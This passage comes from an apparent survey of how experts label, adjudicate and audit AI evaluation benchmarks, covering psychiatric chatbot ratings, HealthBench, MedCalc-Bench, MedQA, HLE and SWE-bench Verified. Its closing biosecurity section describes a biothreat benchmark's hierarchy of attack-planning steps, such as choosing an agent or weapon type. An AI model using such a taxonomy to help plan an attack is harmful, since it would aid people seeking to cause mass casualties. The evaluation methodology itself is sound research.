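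### Is the disagreement principled?

The ratings for boundaries are the best evidence for this view, because their pattern is too regular to come from careless rating. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. Expert C wanted the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while Expert A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't pose as a therapist.

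But the rubric made this dispute likely. It describes a 4 as clearly stating the chatbot's role and recommending professional care, and a 2 as lacking a disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and recommends a doctor fits neither description. Expert C apparently based the score on the missing disclaimer, and Expert A on the referral. Separate yes-or-no criteria for the disclaimer and the referral would probably have removed much of the disagreement. The team would still have to decide whether a chatbot must always state its role, but it could decide this once, during task design, and psychiatrists could then report whether the statement was there without giving up their clinical philosophies.

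The harm ratings fit the explanation less well. Expert C gave the highest average scores for severity (4.73) and likelihood (4.78), which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that Expert C saw the most harm. But in the printed rubric, which the psychiatrists had in front of them as they rated, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If Expert C followed the rubric, the expert the researchers describe as the strictest saw the least harm. If Expert C reversed the scale, some of the disagreement comes from that error.

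The evidence that experts disagree most about suicide is also weaker than it sounds. The three ratings typically fell 0.598 points from their average for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.602 for hallucinations and 0.564 for delusions, so the two pairs are practically tied. The lowest figure was 0.461, for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26), though each category had only 36 answers.

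These disagreements could change a safety conclusion, depending on the decision. If a hospital required an average score of at least 3 for boundaries, the answers would pass with Expert A (3.82) or Expert B (3.54) and fail with Expert C (2.13). Averaged across all three experts, the score is 3.16, so the answers would pass despite Expert C's failing score. A ranking of models might stay the same despite such differences in strictness, but Jafari and colleagues report only how much the psychiatrists disagreed about each model, not which model each rated highest. In Li and colleagues' study of counseling answers, one model had a clear lead even though the professionals often flagged different sentences.

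A larger panel would make the average more repeatable. If one rater's ICC is *r*, the average of *k* similar raters has an ICC of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A team would need 14 psychiatrists per answer for severity of harm, and 32 for boundaries, to reach a reliability of 0.75, which Koo and Li call good. Even with 32, the boundaries ratings would only give a more precise estimate of a mixture of two standards.

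The study had one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't separate the outlook from the person. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so the study also can't show how often the psychiatrists would have disagreed with themselves. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that other panels need to replicate it.

### How physicians built and graded HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, provides a much larger sample of expert judgments. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries and that it contains 5,000 health conversations on seven themes. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. *TheraAgent* (2026) explains that an answer's score is the number of points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

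An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets. To check the judge, physicians marked whether a large set of answers met 34 criteria that apply across many conversations. The physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether an answer met a criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 answer-criterion pairs, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs. Since they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, this disagreement rate corresponds to a kappa a little below 0.4.

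Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the labels by source. The physician accounted for 2.4% and the criterion for 15.8%, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained.

The 2.4% means that graders who were strict or lenient overall were not the main problem. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the dispute rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The psychiatrists' average ratings differed far more, perhaps because a yes-or-no question about one criterion leaves less room for general strictness than a five-point scale does. A physician can still be strict about one thing, as Expert C was about disclaimers. When Borgohain and Mariathas accounted for this, it explained roughly 8% of the variation, about half of what had been attributed to the criterion.

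The leftover 81.8% of the variance includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers, because the analysis has no separate term for whether an answer clearly meets a criterion or clearly doesn't. A rough calculation separates the two. Physicians grading the same case disagree about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no labels the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 61% of it is disagreement, including the 2.4% from differences in physicians' general strictness. That means the leftover 81.8% is roughly 59 percentage points of disagreement and 23 points of real differences that the physicians agreed on.

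Physicians disagreed about as often on cases in their own specialty as on others. But Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could easily have missed an effect of specialist knowledge.

### Missing context and medical ambiguity

In a separate process, physicians had agreed on whether each user's message left something uncertain and whether more information could resolve the uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas used these judgments to compare dispute rates for 8,526 cases.

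| What was uncertain | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only the medicine itself | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context raised the rate of disputes from 13.2% to 28.0%, multiplying the odds by 2.55. True medical ambiguity had essentially no effect (odds ratio 1.01). The physicians could apparently agree on how a chatbot should handle a question that medicine has not settled. They had more trouble agreeing when they didn't know enough about the patient, perhaps because each imagined a different one. In the psychiatric study, Expert B described imagining a patient in this way.

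An item writer can address this by supplying a missing fact or fixing an ambiguous sentence. Completing every message would make the labels more reliable but the test less realistic, because real patients leave things out. The writer could instead leave the message incomplete and state in the criterion whether the chatbot must ask for the missing fact before giving advice or may give advice for each possibility. The two clinicians in Afrasyab's study may have disagreed on this question.

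Better item writing would still leave most disputes in place. The three categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, so knowing a case's category hardly helps to predict a dispute. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context. If better items lowered that rate to 13.2%, the dispute rate across all 8,526 cases would fall from about 19% to 13%, a worthwhile reduction of nearly a third.

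The comparison also doesn't prove that missing context caused the disputes, because incomplete messages may come with vaguer criteria, such as whether the chatbot asked for enough information. A better test would add the missing facts to a random half of the messages and have physicians grade the new answers on the same criteria.

Physicians disputed 30.0% of cases about seeking context and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals, the two highest rates among the seven themes. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* singles out the same two areas as places where models remained unreliable. Some of that apparent unreliability may come from the grading.

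Physicians may also disagree partly because each of them is inconsistent from one reading to the next. As in the psychiatric study, nobody graded the same case twice, so this can't be measured. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who reread borderline slides repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Narrower questions

Experts agree more when the material they are given contains the answer. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to insert errors, such as an invented test result or a skipped allergy check, into step-by-step medical reasoning. Physicians then judged which steps were wrong. Two physicians working independently on 1,000 examples gave the same label to 84.7% of 5,763 steps (kappa = 0.691).

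That figure may be too high because both physicians saw the same labels proposed by the system, and any labels they accepted counted as their own. If both had approved every label without reading it, they would have agreed perfectly.

A second physician checked the first one's work, but under an unusual rule, a correction counted only if at least two of three language models supported it. The team dropped 1,600 of 14,982 candidates because their corrections failed this vote. If the models make the same mistakes, the rule removes the cases in which the physicians knew better. Physician review still improved the training data. A model trained on the reviewed examples detected 6.6 percentage points more of the errors than one trained on unreviewed examples, and it raised a false alarm on 2.1% of error-free examples instead of 5.6%. The test labels came from the same review process, which may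 have favored the model trained on reviewed examples.

Experts can disagree even when they choose from a short list of answers. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Each option has a tag for each of four values (the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice), showing whether the option promotes, violates or is neutral toward that value. Language models drafted the dilemmas and tags. Physicians then rejected 60 of 110 candidates and revised the tags in 36% of the final 50. When eight physicians later tagged the final set again, pairs of them chose the same tag only 59.0% of the time (alpha of 0.527). In 83% of disagreements, one tag was neutral and the other was not, so the physicians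 seldom took opposite sides.

Chandak and colleagues use the tags to infer a model's value priorities from the options it chooses, and they measured how much the tags affect their conclusions. Replacing the original tags with the new ones largely preserved the ranking of 12 models by how closely their priorities matched those of 25 physicians (Kendall's tau = 0.788). However, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking of four values for only 2. Claims that one model is closer to physicians than another are therefore more reliable than claims that a particular model prioritizes autonomy.

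The 25 physicians also chose between the options themselves. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither option won more than 70% of their votes. Treating the majority's choice as correct in those cases would penalize a model for siding with a large minority of physicians.

### What discussion changed in eye screening

Some teams settle disputed labels without discussion. A single physician settled them in an audit of MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, and lawyers who disagree can sometimes defer to a court's ruling. The clearest measurement of how discussion affects a model's score comes from Google. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied retinal photographs from patients with diabetes, a disease that can damage the eye's blood vessels and cause blindness.

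Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs on a five-level scale from no disease to the most advanced form. They then discussed every photograph on which they had disagreed until they reached consensus. The majority vote from their initial grades matched the consensus on about 94% of the photographs, with a weighted kappa of 0.91. Of the 210 photographs that the consensus rated as moderate disease or worse, the majority vote had missed 25, or 11.9%. It had also overrated 10 milder ones. Overall agreement was high despite the missed disease because most of the photographs showed healthy eyes.

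Krause and colleagues then scored three versions of a model against both sets of labels. Each score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model rates a random photograph with moderate or worse disease above a random one without it.

| Model | Majority vote | Consensus after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original, with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
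| Full new model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The order of the models did not change, but a screening program that required 0.97 would have accepted the second model under the majority vote and rejected it under the consensus reached through discussion. Further development also looked more valuable under the consensus, where moving from the second model to the third gained 0.026, compared with 0.008 under the majority vote. The full model may have had an advantage, because Google had tuned it on other photographs that specialists graded through the same kind of discussion.

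Discussion worked partly because the specialists could point to things in the photographs. Dust on the lens can look like a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and real microaneurysms are easy to miss. The specialists also found that they had been using different definitions. For swelling near the center of the retina, some counted deposits within two disc diameters and others within one, until they settled on the narrower limit. Jafari and colleagues worry that long discussion produces conformity, but here the specialists agreed more partly because they had started applying the same rule. The psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers also came partly from applying different rules.

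Krause and colleagues had no outside standard for checking whether the consensus was right. A persuasive specialist could have talked two colleagues out of a correct grade, and the researchers would have counted the original majority vote as the error.

### Keeping the disagreement in the score

When the material can't settle a dispute, a team can keep every expert's label and score the model against all of them. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) developed a method for doing this with skin conditions in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*. They distinguish uncertainty caused by unreliable labeling from that caused by limited information, such as a photograph that doesn't show enough to identify the disease. The method uses the dermatologists' lists of possible diagnoses to estimate a range of plausible probabilities for each condition. It then draws many samples from that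 range, scores the model against each sample and averages the results.

Stutz and colleagues found that the usual practice of giving each case a single label makes models look better than they are. For example, suppose dermatologists consider eczema 60% likely and psoriasis 40% likely in each of 100 patients. The usual practice would label all 100 as eczema, so a model that always answers "eczema" would score 100%. If the dermatologists' probabilities are right, it would be correct for only about 60 patients.

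The method of combining labels can also change which model wins. Suppose a hospital is comparing two chatbots. It accepts a chatbot if at most 8% of its answers are dangerous, and buys the safer one if both pass. Three physicians label 100 answers from each chatbot.

| Physicians who call the answer dangerous | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 90 |
| One | 14 | 2 |
| Two | 4 | 3 |
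| All three | 2 | 5 |

A majority vote counts only the answers in the last two rows as dangerous. Suppose the physicians instead discuss every split answer and agree that 9 of chatbot A's 18 and 4 of chatbot B's 5 are dangerous. To retain the distribution of labels, the hospital counts an answer with one vote as a third of a dangerous answer and an answer with two votes as two-thirds.

| Method | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | What the hospital does |
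|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 6% | 8% | Buys A |
| Discussion | 11% | 9% | Buys neither |
| Retained distribution | 9.3% | 7.7% | Buys B |

Chatbot A does well under the majority vote because that method ignores 14 warnings that each came from only one physician. If that physician noticed a drug interaction that the others missed, the answer is dangerous and discussion is the best method, because it gives the physician a chance to explain the warning. A vote would miss the danger, as it would have missed the misconception about skin thickness in Pfohl and colleagues' study. If the physicians have different standards for how cautious a chatbot should be, a discussion mostly reveals who is more persuasive. The hospital could use the retained labels to estimate how often its own physicians are likely to object.

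A hospital could use both methods, discussing split answers to catch oversights and keeping the votes that remain split. In the example, it would discuss 23 of 200 answers. At least two physicians would still need to grade every answer first, because disputes are hard to predict. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict them from features such as an answer's length and the criterion's wording, but reached an AUC of only 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. Two graders may also be too few. In 94.1% of HealthBench's cases, only two physicians gave a grade, so most disputes are ties that a vote can't break.

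Scoring against a distribution takes little extra work once the labels exist. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that common measures such as AUC have versions that accept probabilities as labels and are about as quick to compute as the standard ones. It also cites a 2018 finding that rankings in medical-imaging competitions changed depending on who annotated the images and how the organizers combined the labels.

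A team that keeps each expert's labels can also score the experts. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) sets aside one of three dermatologists at a time and scores both that dermatologist and the models against the other two. If the dermatologist does no better than a model, the model's low score may reflect the difficulty of the photographs more than the model's ability. The comparison requires knowing which dermatologist gave which diagnoses, which could be determined from the public dataset for only 78 of 318 eligible cases. The dermatologists were less confident and listed more possible diagnoses in those 78 cases than in the rest, so the comparison covers unusually difficult cases.

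## Expert audits of finished datasets

Experts who audit a finished dataset have to find wrong labels that everyone may have missed, whereas adjudicators settle disputes that someone has already noticed. The most closely audited example is MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether a model can use a patient's notes to compute a medical score, such as an estimate of kidney function or blood clot risk.

### How models helped write the answer key

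*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) covers 55 calculators that are popular on MDCalc, a website for clinicians. GPT-3.5 picked suitable patients from more than 180,000 public notes, and GPT-4 extracted the values each calculator needed, such as age or creatinine. The researchers' scripts then turned the values into scores. The search found no usable notes for 21 calculators, so the team generated notes from templates for 10 of them and had clinicians write notes for the other 11. The finished test had 1,047 items.

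The paper says medical professionals verified and corrected the extracted values before release, while its supplement says the paper's authors did. Both accounts describe a check of the values, but a mistake in a script can make every label for a calculator wrong even when all the values are right.

The best model at the time, GPT-4, scored 50.9%. Khandekar and colleagues concluded that no model was ready for medical calculations, and that a model should pass the test before anyone considers it for such work. A hospital that followed this advice could reject a model because its answer didn't match a wrong label.

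### The three-phase audit

Ye and colleagues used a language model for the first two phases of their audit so that physicians would spend time only on the most doubtful items. In the first phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro read each note together with the original label, the extracted values and the scoring rule, and could search the web. The team ran it five times per item and flagged a label if the model judged it wrong in at least four runs. This flagged 279 labels (26.6%). A physician then reviewed seven of them and agreed with the model's criticism each time.

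In the second phase, the same model computed each score from the note and the question alone. It could look up the scoring rule, run code, or answer that the score couldn't be computed from the note. The five runs agreed closely enough to produce a new label for 887 items. On 220 of these, the new label differed from the original by more than 5%, and on another 66 it was "unknown". These 286 items make up 27.3% of the test, which the paper's summary reports as "at least 27%".

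The errors were of three kinds. GPT-4 had misread some notes. In one case it mistook a hemoglobin of 17.1 for the patient's albumin, although no patient could have an albumin that high, and the script used it to calculate a meaningless score of −2.75. Some scripts applied the wrong rule, including one that double-counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Other questions made no sense for the patient. One required a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar for a woman whose blood sugar was dangerously low.

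In the third phase, three physicians recomputed 50 of the 286 disputed scores, with one physician per item. In most cases, they saw only the note and the question. The physicians' scores matched the new labels on 37 items (74%) and the original labels on 10 (20%).

### What 50 disputed items leave unproved

Ye and colleagues ranked the items by how far the two labels disagreed and drew the 50 from that list, so at least one label was nearly always wrong. The 20% therefore does not estimate the overall accuracy of the original labels. The two labels agreed on 601 of the 887 items with a new label.

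The physicians' results also cast doubt on "at least 27%". If the 50 items were typical of the 286, the original label was wrong on about 229 of them, or 22% of the whole test, with a range of 18% to 24% from sampling error alone. The physicians contradicted the new labels on 13 of the 50 items, which by the same reasoning would mean about 74 wrong labels in the replacement key.

The true error rate could be higher than 27%, because no physician checked the items outside the disputed group. These include 601 items whose labels agreed and 160 for which the five runs produced no consistent answer. The labels may agree because GPT-4 and Gemini made the same mistake, and the ImageNet audit showed that an automatic filter can miss many errors. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues treat all 761 items as having two labels within 5% of each other, but the 160 without a consistent answer have no new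 label to compare.

Another limitation was the use of only one physician per item. The physicians often blamed the question in their comments. Many notes follow a patient for weeks without saying which day the score should describe. In other cases, the scoring rule had changed. Older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) converted large methadone doses to morphine equivalents by multiplying by 12, while the current guidance multiplies by 4.7. A patient who takes 80 mg a day therefore gets a score of 960 or 376, and a careful physician could defend either. With only one physician, the reference answer depended on which rule that person used. Having a second physician review even some of the 50 items would have shown how often physicians reach different answers.

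Even so, the gap between 37 and 10 matches is too large for an unlucky choice of physician to explain. The audit gives strong evidence that the new labels are better than the original key where the two conflict, but much weaker evidence about the exact number of errors.

### What the new labels did to the scores

Ye and colleagues graded four leading models' answers to the 887 items against both the original and the new labels. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% under the original labels and 16 to 23 points higher under the new ones. The gains differed by up to 7 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst models under the original labels, so the correction could also have changed the models' ranking.

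The answers were the same, so the whole gain comes from the grading, but part of it may reflect a change in the task. On 66 items (7.4%), declining to compute a score counts as correct under the new key, while the original key always required a number. Another language model produced most of the new key using web search and code, the same tools used by the models it was grading. If they share a misreading, it is marked correct. The true accuracy is probably closer to the new scores than to the old ones, but physicians measured it directly on only 50 items.

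The choice of version affected scores that a hospital might have relied on. When Anthropic announced its healthcare products in January 2026, it reported a MedCalc-Bench score of 54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ye and colleagues tested the model themselves and got 62.6% on the original version and 80.5% on a revision that the benchmark's creators had begun to release in November 2025. They concluded that Anthropic had probably used the original. A hospital that required 70% would have accepted the model only on the revised version. However, the revision replaced about 70% of the test items and annotations, so the 18-point difference reflects more than corrected labels.

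### Training on the wrong answers

Developers also use benchmark labels to train models. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 MedCalc-Bench training items. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones, and kept everything else the same.

Both copies started at 28% on the 50 items that the physicians had labeled. Late in training, the copy with the new labels averaged 51.9% and the copy with the original labels 38.4%. The 13.5-point gap is about seven items, and the audit had chosen the 50 items because their two labels disagreed. Across all 887 items the gap was 8.7 points, but those grading labels came from the same process that had produced one copy's training data. On three other medical tests, including two revisions of MedCalc-Bench, the gap was about one point.

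The experiment matters for evaluation because a model that has learned a labeler's mistakes can outscore a better model, as the label-error formula showed. In a survey of published MedCalc-Bench results, a system trained on the original training set had the highest score, 74%. Some of its lead over models not trained on that set may come from learning the set's label errors.

### Other audits of the same test

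Two further audits looked for different faults. The survey comes from one of them, Krohn-Grimberghe's *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026). In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) reviewed the original test, had clinicians recheck doubtful items, and deleted 108 items, or 10.3% of the test.

Most of the faults Wang and colleagues found affected many items at once. The script for estimating a baby's due date contained a mistyped formula. Another script added a point to every woman's blood clot risk score, although the real rule adds it only for pregnancy and certain related conditions. A question about heart rhythm asked for seconds while the key used milliseconds. On another 45 items, the correct answer was negative and the script had swapped the upper and lower limits of the accepted range, so no answer could pass. Wang and colleagues deleted only one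 item for an error confined to its own answer.

This pattern helps explain why they found so many fewer errors than Ye and colleagues. A reviewer who compares 55 scripts with the published rules will find a bad formula, but must go back to the patient's notes to find a misread hemoglobin value. Many of the script errors could also be found without medical training, such as the swapped limits, which a programmer could have spotted.

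Wang and colleagues then changed the scoring. The original test accepts most numerical answers within 5% of the label, regardless of how the model reached them. The new method also required the right formula, the right values and correct arithmetic, with a much smaller margin of error for the calculation. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

The original 5% margin accepted most mistakes in calculating sodium, because sodium varies so little between patients. In one example, a patient had a sodium of 127 and a glucose of 527, and the question asked for the sodium corrected for high glucose. The correct formula adds 0.024 for each unit of glucose above 100, which gives 137.2. The model instead added 0.016 for every unit of glucose, including the first 100, and got 135.4, which passed. Even at a glucose of 1,000, the wrong formula gives 143.0 against a correct 148.6 and still passes.

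Correcting the labels therefore raised models' scores, while checking their reasoning lowered them. A hospital that only needs a number close enough to act on may prefer the corrected labels and the original margin. If it wants assurance that the model will also be right for the next patient, it should check whether the model uses the correct formula.

Krohn-Grimberghe questioned whether the test should require models to remember formulas, since physicians look them up. When the prompt included the formula or scoring rule, the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. On a quarter of the items, the accuracy of its successor, GLM-4.7, rose from 36.0% to 85.5%. The ranking of the two models reversed, though Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that the older model had been running code for its arithmetic without being told to.

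Khandekar and colleagues deliberately included formula recall as one of the three abilities the test measures, so the objection is about construct validity. A low score may mean that a model misreads patients' notes, which is dangerous, or that it fails to recall a formula any hospital could supply. Adding the formula to the prompt can distinguish these two causes without new patients or labels, which relabeling cannot do.

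These experiments used a later version of the dataset, MedCalc-Bench Verified, which still contained errors. GLM-4.6V had failed 198 items even when given the formula. Krohn-Grimberghe gave those items to GPT-5.2, which solved 140. Of the remaining 58, the audit attributed 19 to the answer key or the grading and 29 to the model, and left 10 undecided. Ten of the 19 involved APACHE II, an intensive-care score that Wang and colleagues had already removed from their version. Because the scripts misspelled "liver disease", no patient with that condition received the relevant points.

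This audit involved the least expertise of the three, because Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone and relied on language models for the medical review. At least one of the more than 20 listed corrections replaced an older liver score with a newer one, which is a choice between versions rather than the correction of an error.

### Physicians review exam questions

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions like those on the US medical licensing exam. Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), who introduced Google's Med-Gemini models in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, had at least three US physicians review every question in the test set. Each physician answered the question, judged the official answer and noted any missing information, such as a figure or a laboratory result.

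When all three physicians on a panel had to agree that a question was faulty, they found that 3.8% of the questions lacked information, 2.9% had wrong labels and 0.7% had more than one correct answer. Removing these questions raised Med-Gemini's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8%. Requiring only a majority removed up to 20.9% of the questions and raised accuracy to 92.9%. Switching from unanimity to a majority therefore nearly tripled the number of rejected questions but raised accuracy by only about one more point.

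MedQA's label-error rate is far below MedCalc-Bench's, and the errors probably did not change which model ranked higher. Med-Gemini led GPT-4 by 0.9 points. With 2.9% of labels wrong, a true lead of that size would be hidden only if GPT-4 matched the wrong labels about 30 points more often than Med-Gemini did. Saab and colleagues reported corrected scores only for their own model, so the lead on the cleaned test is unknown. Their physicians also judged the official answer directly, which may have made them more willing to accept it.

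Physicians' disagreements with an official answer are harder to interpret when they haven't seen it. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two practicing clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong, without seeing the key. When both clinicians rejected the official answer, the researchers could not tell whether the key was wrong, the question was too hard, or the clinicians, who had trained in the United Kingdom, were following different standards from those of the American exam.

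*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) combined 30 medical benchmarks into one suite and used LLM judges to grade the open-ended tasks. Warner and colleagues noticed that some of the newer models had enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers, which they describe as both a benefit and a problem. A judge that overrides the answer key may grade an answer more accurately, but then the key no longer determines the score, and auditing the key won't show how the judge made its decisions.

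A test with a low overall error rate can still have many errors in one subject. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, manually rechecked questions from MMLU, a popular test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and released the results as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that about 6.5% of all the questions contained errors, but in virology they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. One official answer for preventing Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa. A developer who used the virology questions as a rough check on biological risk could have taken a model's low score as reassurance, even though a virologist would also have scored badly.

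### When experts wrote the questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a 2,500-question test that appeared in 2025, should have been less vulnerable. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions from their own fields. Reviewers with graduate training assessed each question in two rounds, after several leading models had failed to answer it correctly. But the rules did not require them to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

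FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI systems for science, examined the chemistry and biology questions that had no images. It used its own literature-searching agent and human experts to estimate that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and theory predicts that it would be a solid.

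The organizers of HLE reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health, and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. This may be lower than FutureHouse's 29% partly because only the organizers included health questions, but the difference in standards probably matters more. FutureHouse compared answers with published papers, while the organizers asked whether experts disagreed with the answer. Experts may accept an answer that a paper contradicts, for example because the question assumes particular conditions. Neither figure is a count of proven errors, but both are high for a test that specialists wrote and reviewed.

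The requirement that models fail each question probably increased the share of faulty questions. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have wrong answers. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, the other 190 remain. The models will seldom give the same wrong answer as the specialist, so nearly all 50 faulty questions remain too. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21% before any reviewer sees them. Saab and colleagues found a milder form of this effect in MedQA, where Med-Gemini's mistakes were disproportionately on questions that physicians judged faulty.

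*HLE-Verified* (2026) tried to repair the whole dataset, with experts and models checking every question and answer. Experts revised the faulty questions they could fix while trying to preserve what each one tested. The project certified 1,811 of the 2,500 questions, nearly two-thirds of them only after revision, and set aside the other 689 as uncertain. These numbers aren't comparable with the 18% and 29% estimates because the revisions covered faulty wording as well as wrong answers. Seven models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version.

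Serious faults can remain in a dataset after experts have screened it, as happened with SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real problems in computer programs and runs automatic tests on the result. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 professional developers screen 1,699 of its tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and it released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 of the tasks and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected working solutions. It also found signs that models had seen some of the tasks in training. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose to audit ones that its models often failed. But as models solve more of the sound tasks, faulty tasks make up a growing share of those that the best models still fail.

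### What review corrected, deleted and missed

The defects in these datasets fall into three groups, according to what became of them.

| Outcome | Defects |
|---|---|
| Corrected | Misread values and faulty scripts in MedCalc-Bench; repairable questions in HLE |
| Deleted, set aside or marked unanswerable | MedQA questions that had lost a figure; scores that require a test result missing from the notes; 689 uncertain HLE questions |
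| Missed by at least one expert review | MedCalc-Bench values that passed the check before release; wrong answers in HLE; unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified |

Reviewers sometimes deleted questions they could have corrected. Wang and colleagues removed every question about due dates because of one mistyped formula, although correcting it would have repaired all those labels. Deleting whole calculators also narrowed the test. This choice made sense for a study of how models reason, but a hospital interested in intensive care would want APACHE II restored.

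Missing information is harder to repair, since a reviewer can't know, for example, a patient's albumin level if the question omits it. Ye and colleagues kept such items and changed the correct answer to "unknown", so they test whether the model will invent a number. This works for a missing laboratory value but less well for a multiple-choice question without its figure, unless the reviewer also adds an option to decline.

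Whether experts catch a defect seems to depend heavily on how visible it is. When experts reviewed the reworked text questions of *MedXpertQA* (2025), a difficult medical test, they corrected unsuitable answer options in 399 questions and inconsistent information in 73. A reader can see that an answer option doesn't fit the question, but has to look up a formula to find out that it is out of date. The physician who compared rewritten triage vignettes with their originals had a similar advantage, because both versions were on the page.

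Researchers found some of the missed defects only when they examined model failures instead of reading labels. OpenAI examined the tasks that its models kept failing, and Krohn-Grimberghe examined the calculations that GPT-5.2 failed. This approach directs expert time to items that are likely to be faulty, but it finds only the errors that lower a model's score. If the model has learned the same mistake as the labeler, it passes the item, so reviewers have no reason to check it.

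## Biosecurity: construction records and human trials

Some biosecurity datasets have no answer key to audit, partly because a key could help an attacker. Evidence about what experts contribute therefore comes mainly from records of how teams built the datasets and from trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is an older and widely used test. Its biology section has 1,273 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the evaluations of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They thought many WMDP questions were like those in a science quiz, possibly because the test's designers mainly wanted to help developers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. Models already scored close to the maximum.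 Ho and Berg argued that a low score on such a test is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous.

### What threat specialists changed

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, made three objections to question sets like WMDP. First, the questions are unrelated to one another, so a model's average score can understate the risk. A model might fail 75% of them but answer the 25% that together explain one whole step of an attack. Second, the questions concentrate on sophisticated threats, although small groups with little training are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. Third, the questions cover biology but neglect practical decisions such as choosing a target or avoiding the police.

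A later paper in the series added two objections. Existing tests measure whether a model's answer is right, but the important question is whether the model helps more than a web search would. And tests that substitute harmless organisms for dangerous ones may give a wrong estimate of what models know about the dangerous ones.

All five objections concern task design, so correcting WMDP's labels would not resolve any of them. Ackerman and colleagues built a new five-level test for bacterial threats.

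| Level | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 9 | Deciding on a biological weapon |
| Element | 27 | Deciding to pursue a bacterial agent |
| Task | 117 | Finding a type of weapon that suits the group's goals |
| Query | 1,361 | Which such weapons have terrorist groups favored in the past? |
| Prompt | 1,010 | The exact words that the model receives |

Ten biosecurity experts, with backgrounds that included the FBI and academic medicine, criticized a draft of the top two levels and then listed the tasks. Seven experts and eight non-experts, such as graduate students without biological training, wrote 2,991 queries. At least three people, including at least one expert, wrote queries for each task. The team deliberately included non-experts because an untrained attacker would ask an untrained person's questions, so a lay writer may be more realistic than a specialist for this kind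 of item.

The team then cut the queries to 1,361. It removed those that anyone could easily answer without AI and set aside questions about terrorism in general, such as how to communicate covertly, for possible use in other tests. The second cut fits poorly with the objection that earlier tests neglected practical decisions, because an attacker would need this general knowledge too. The published percentages imply that only about 29 of the 942 answers in the later pilot concerned operational security.

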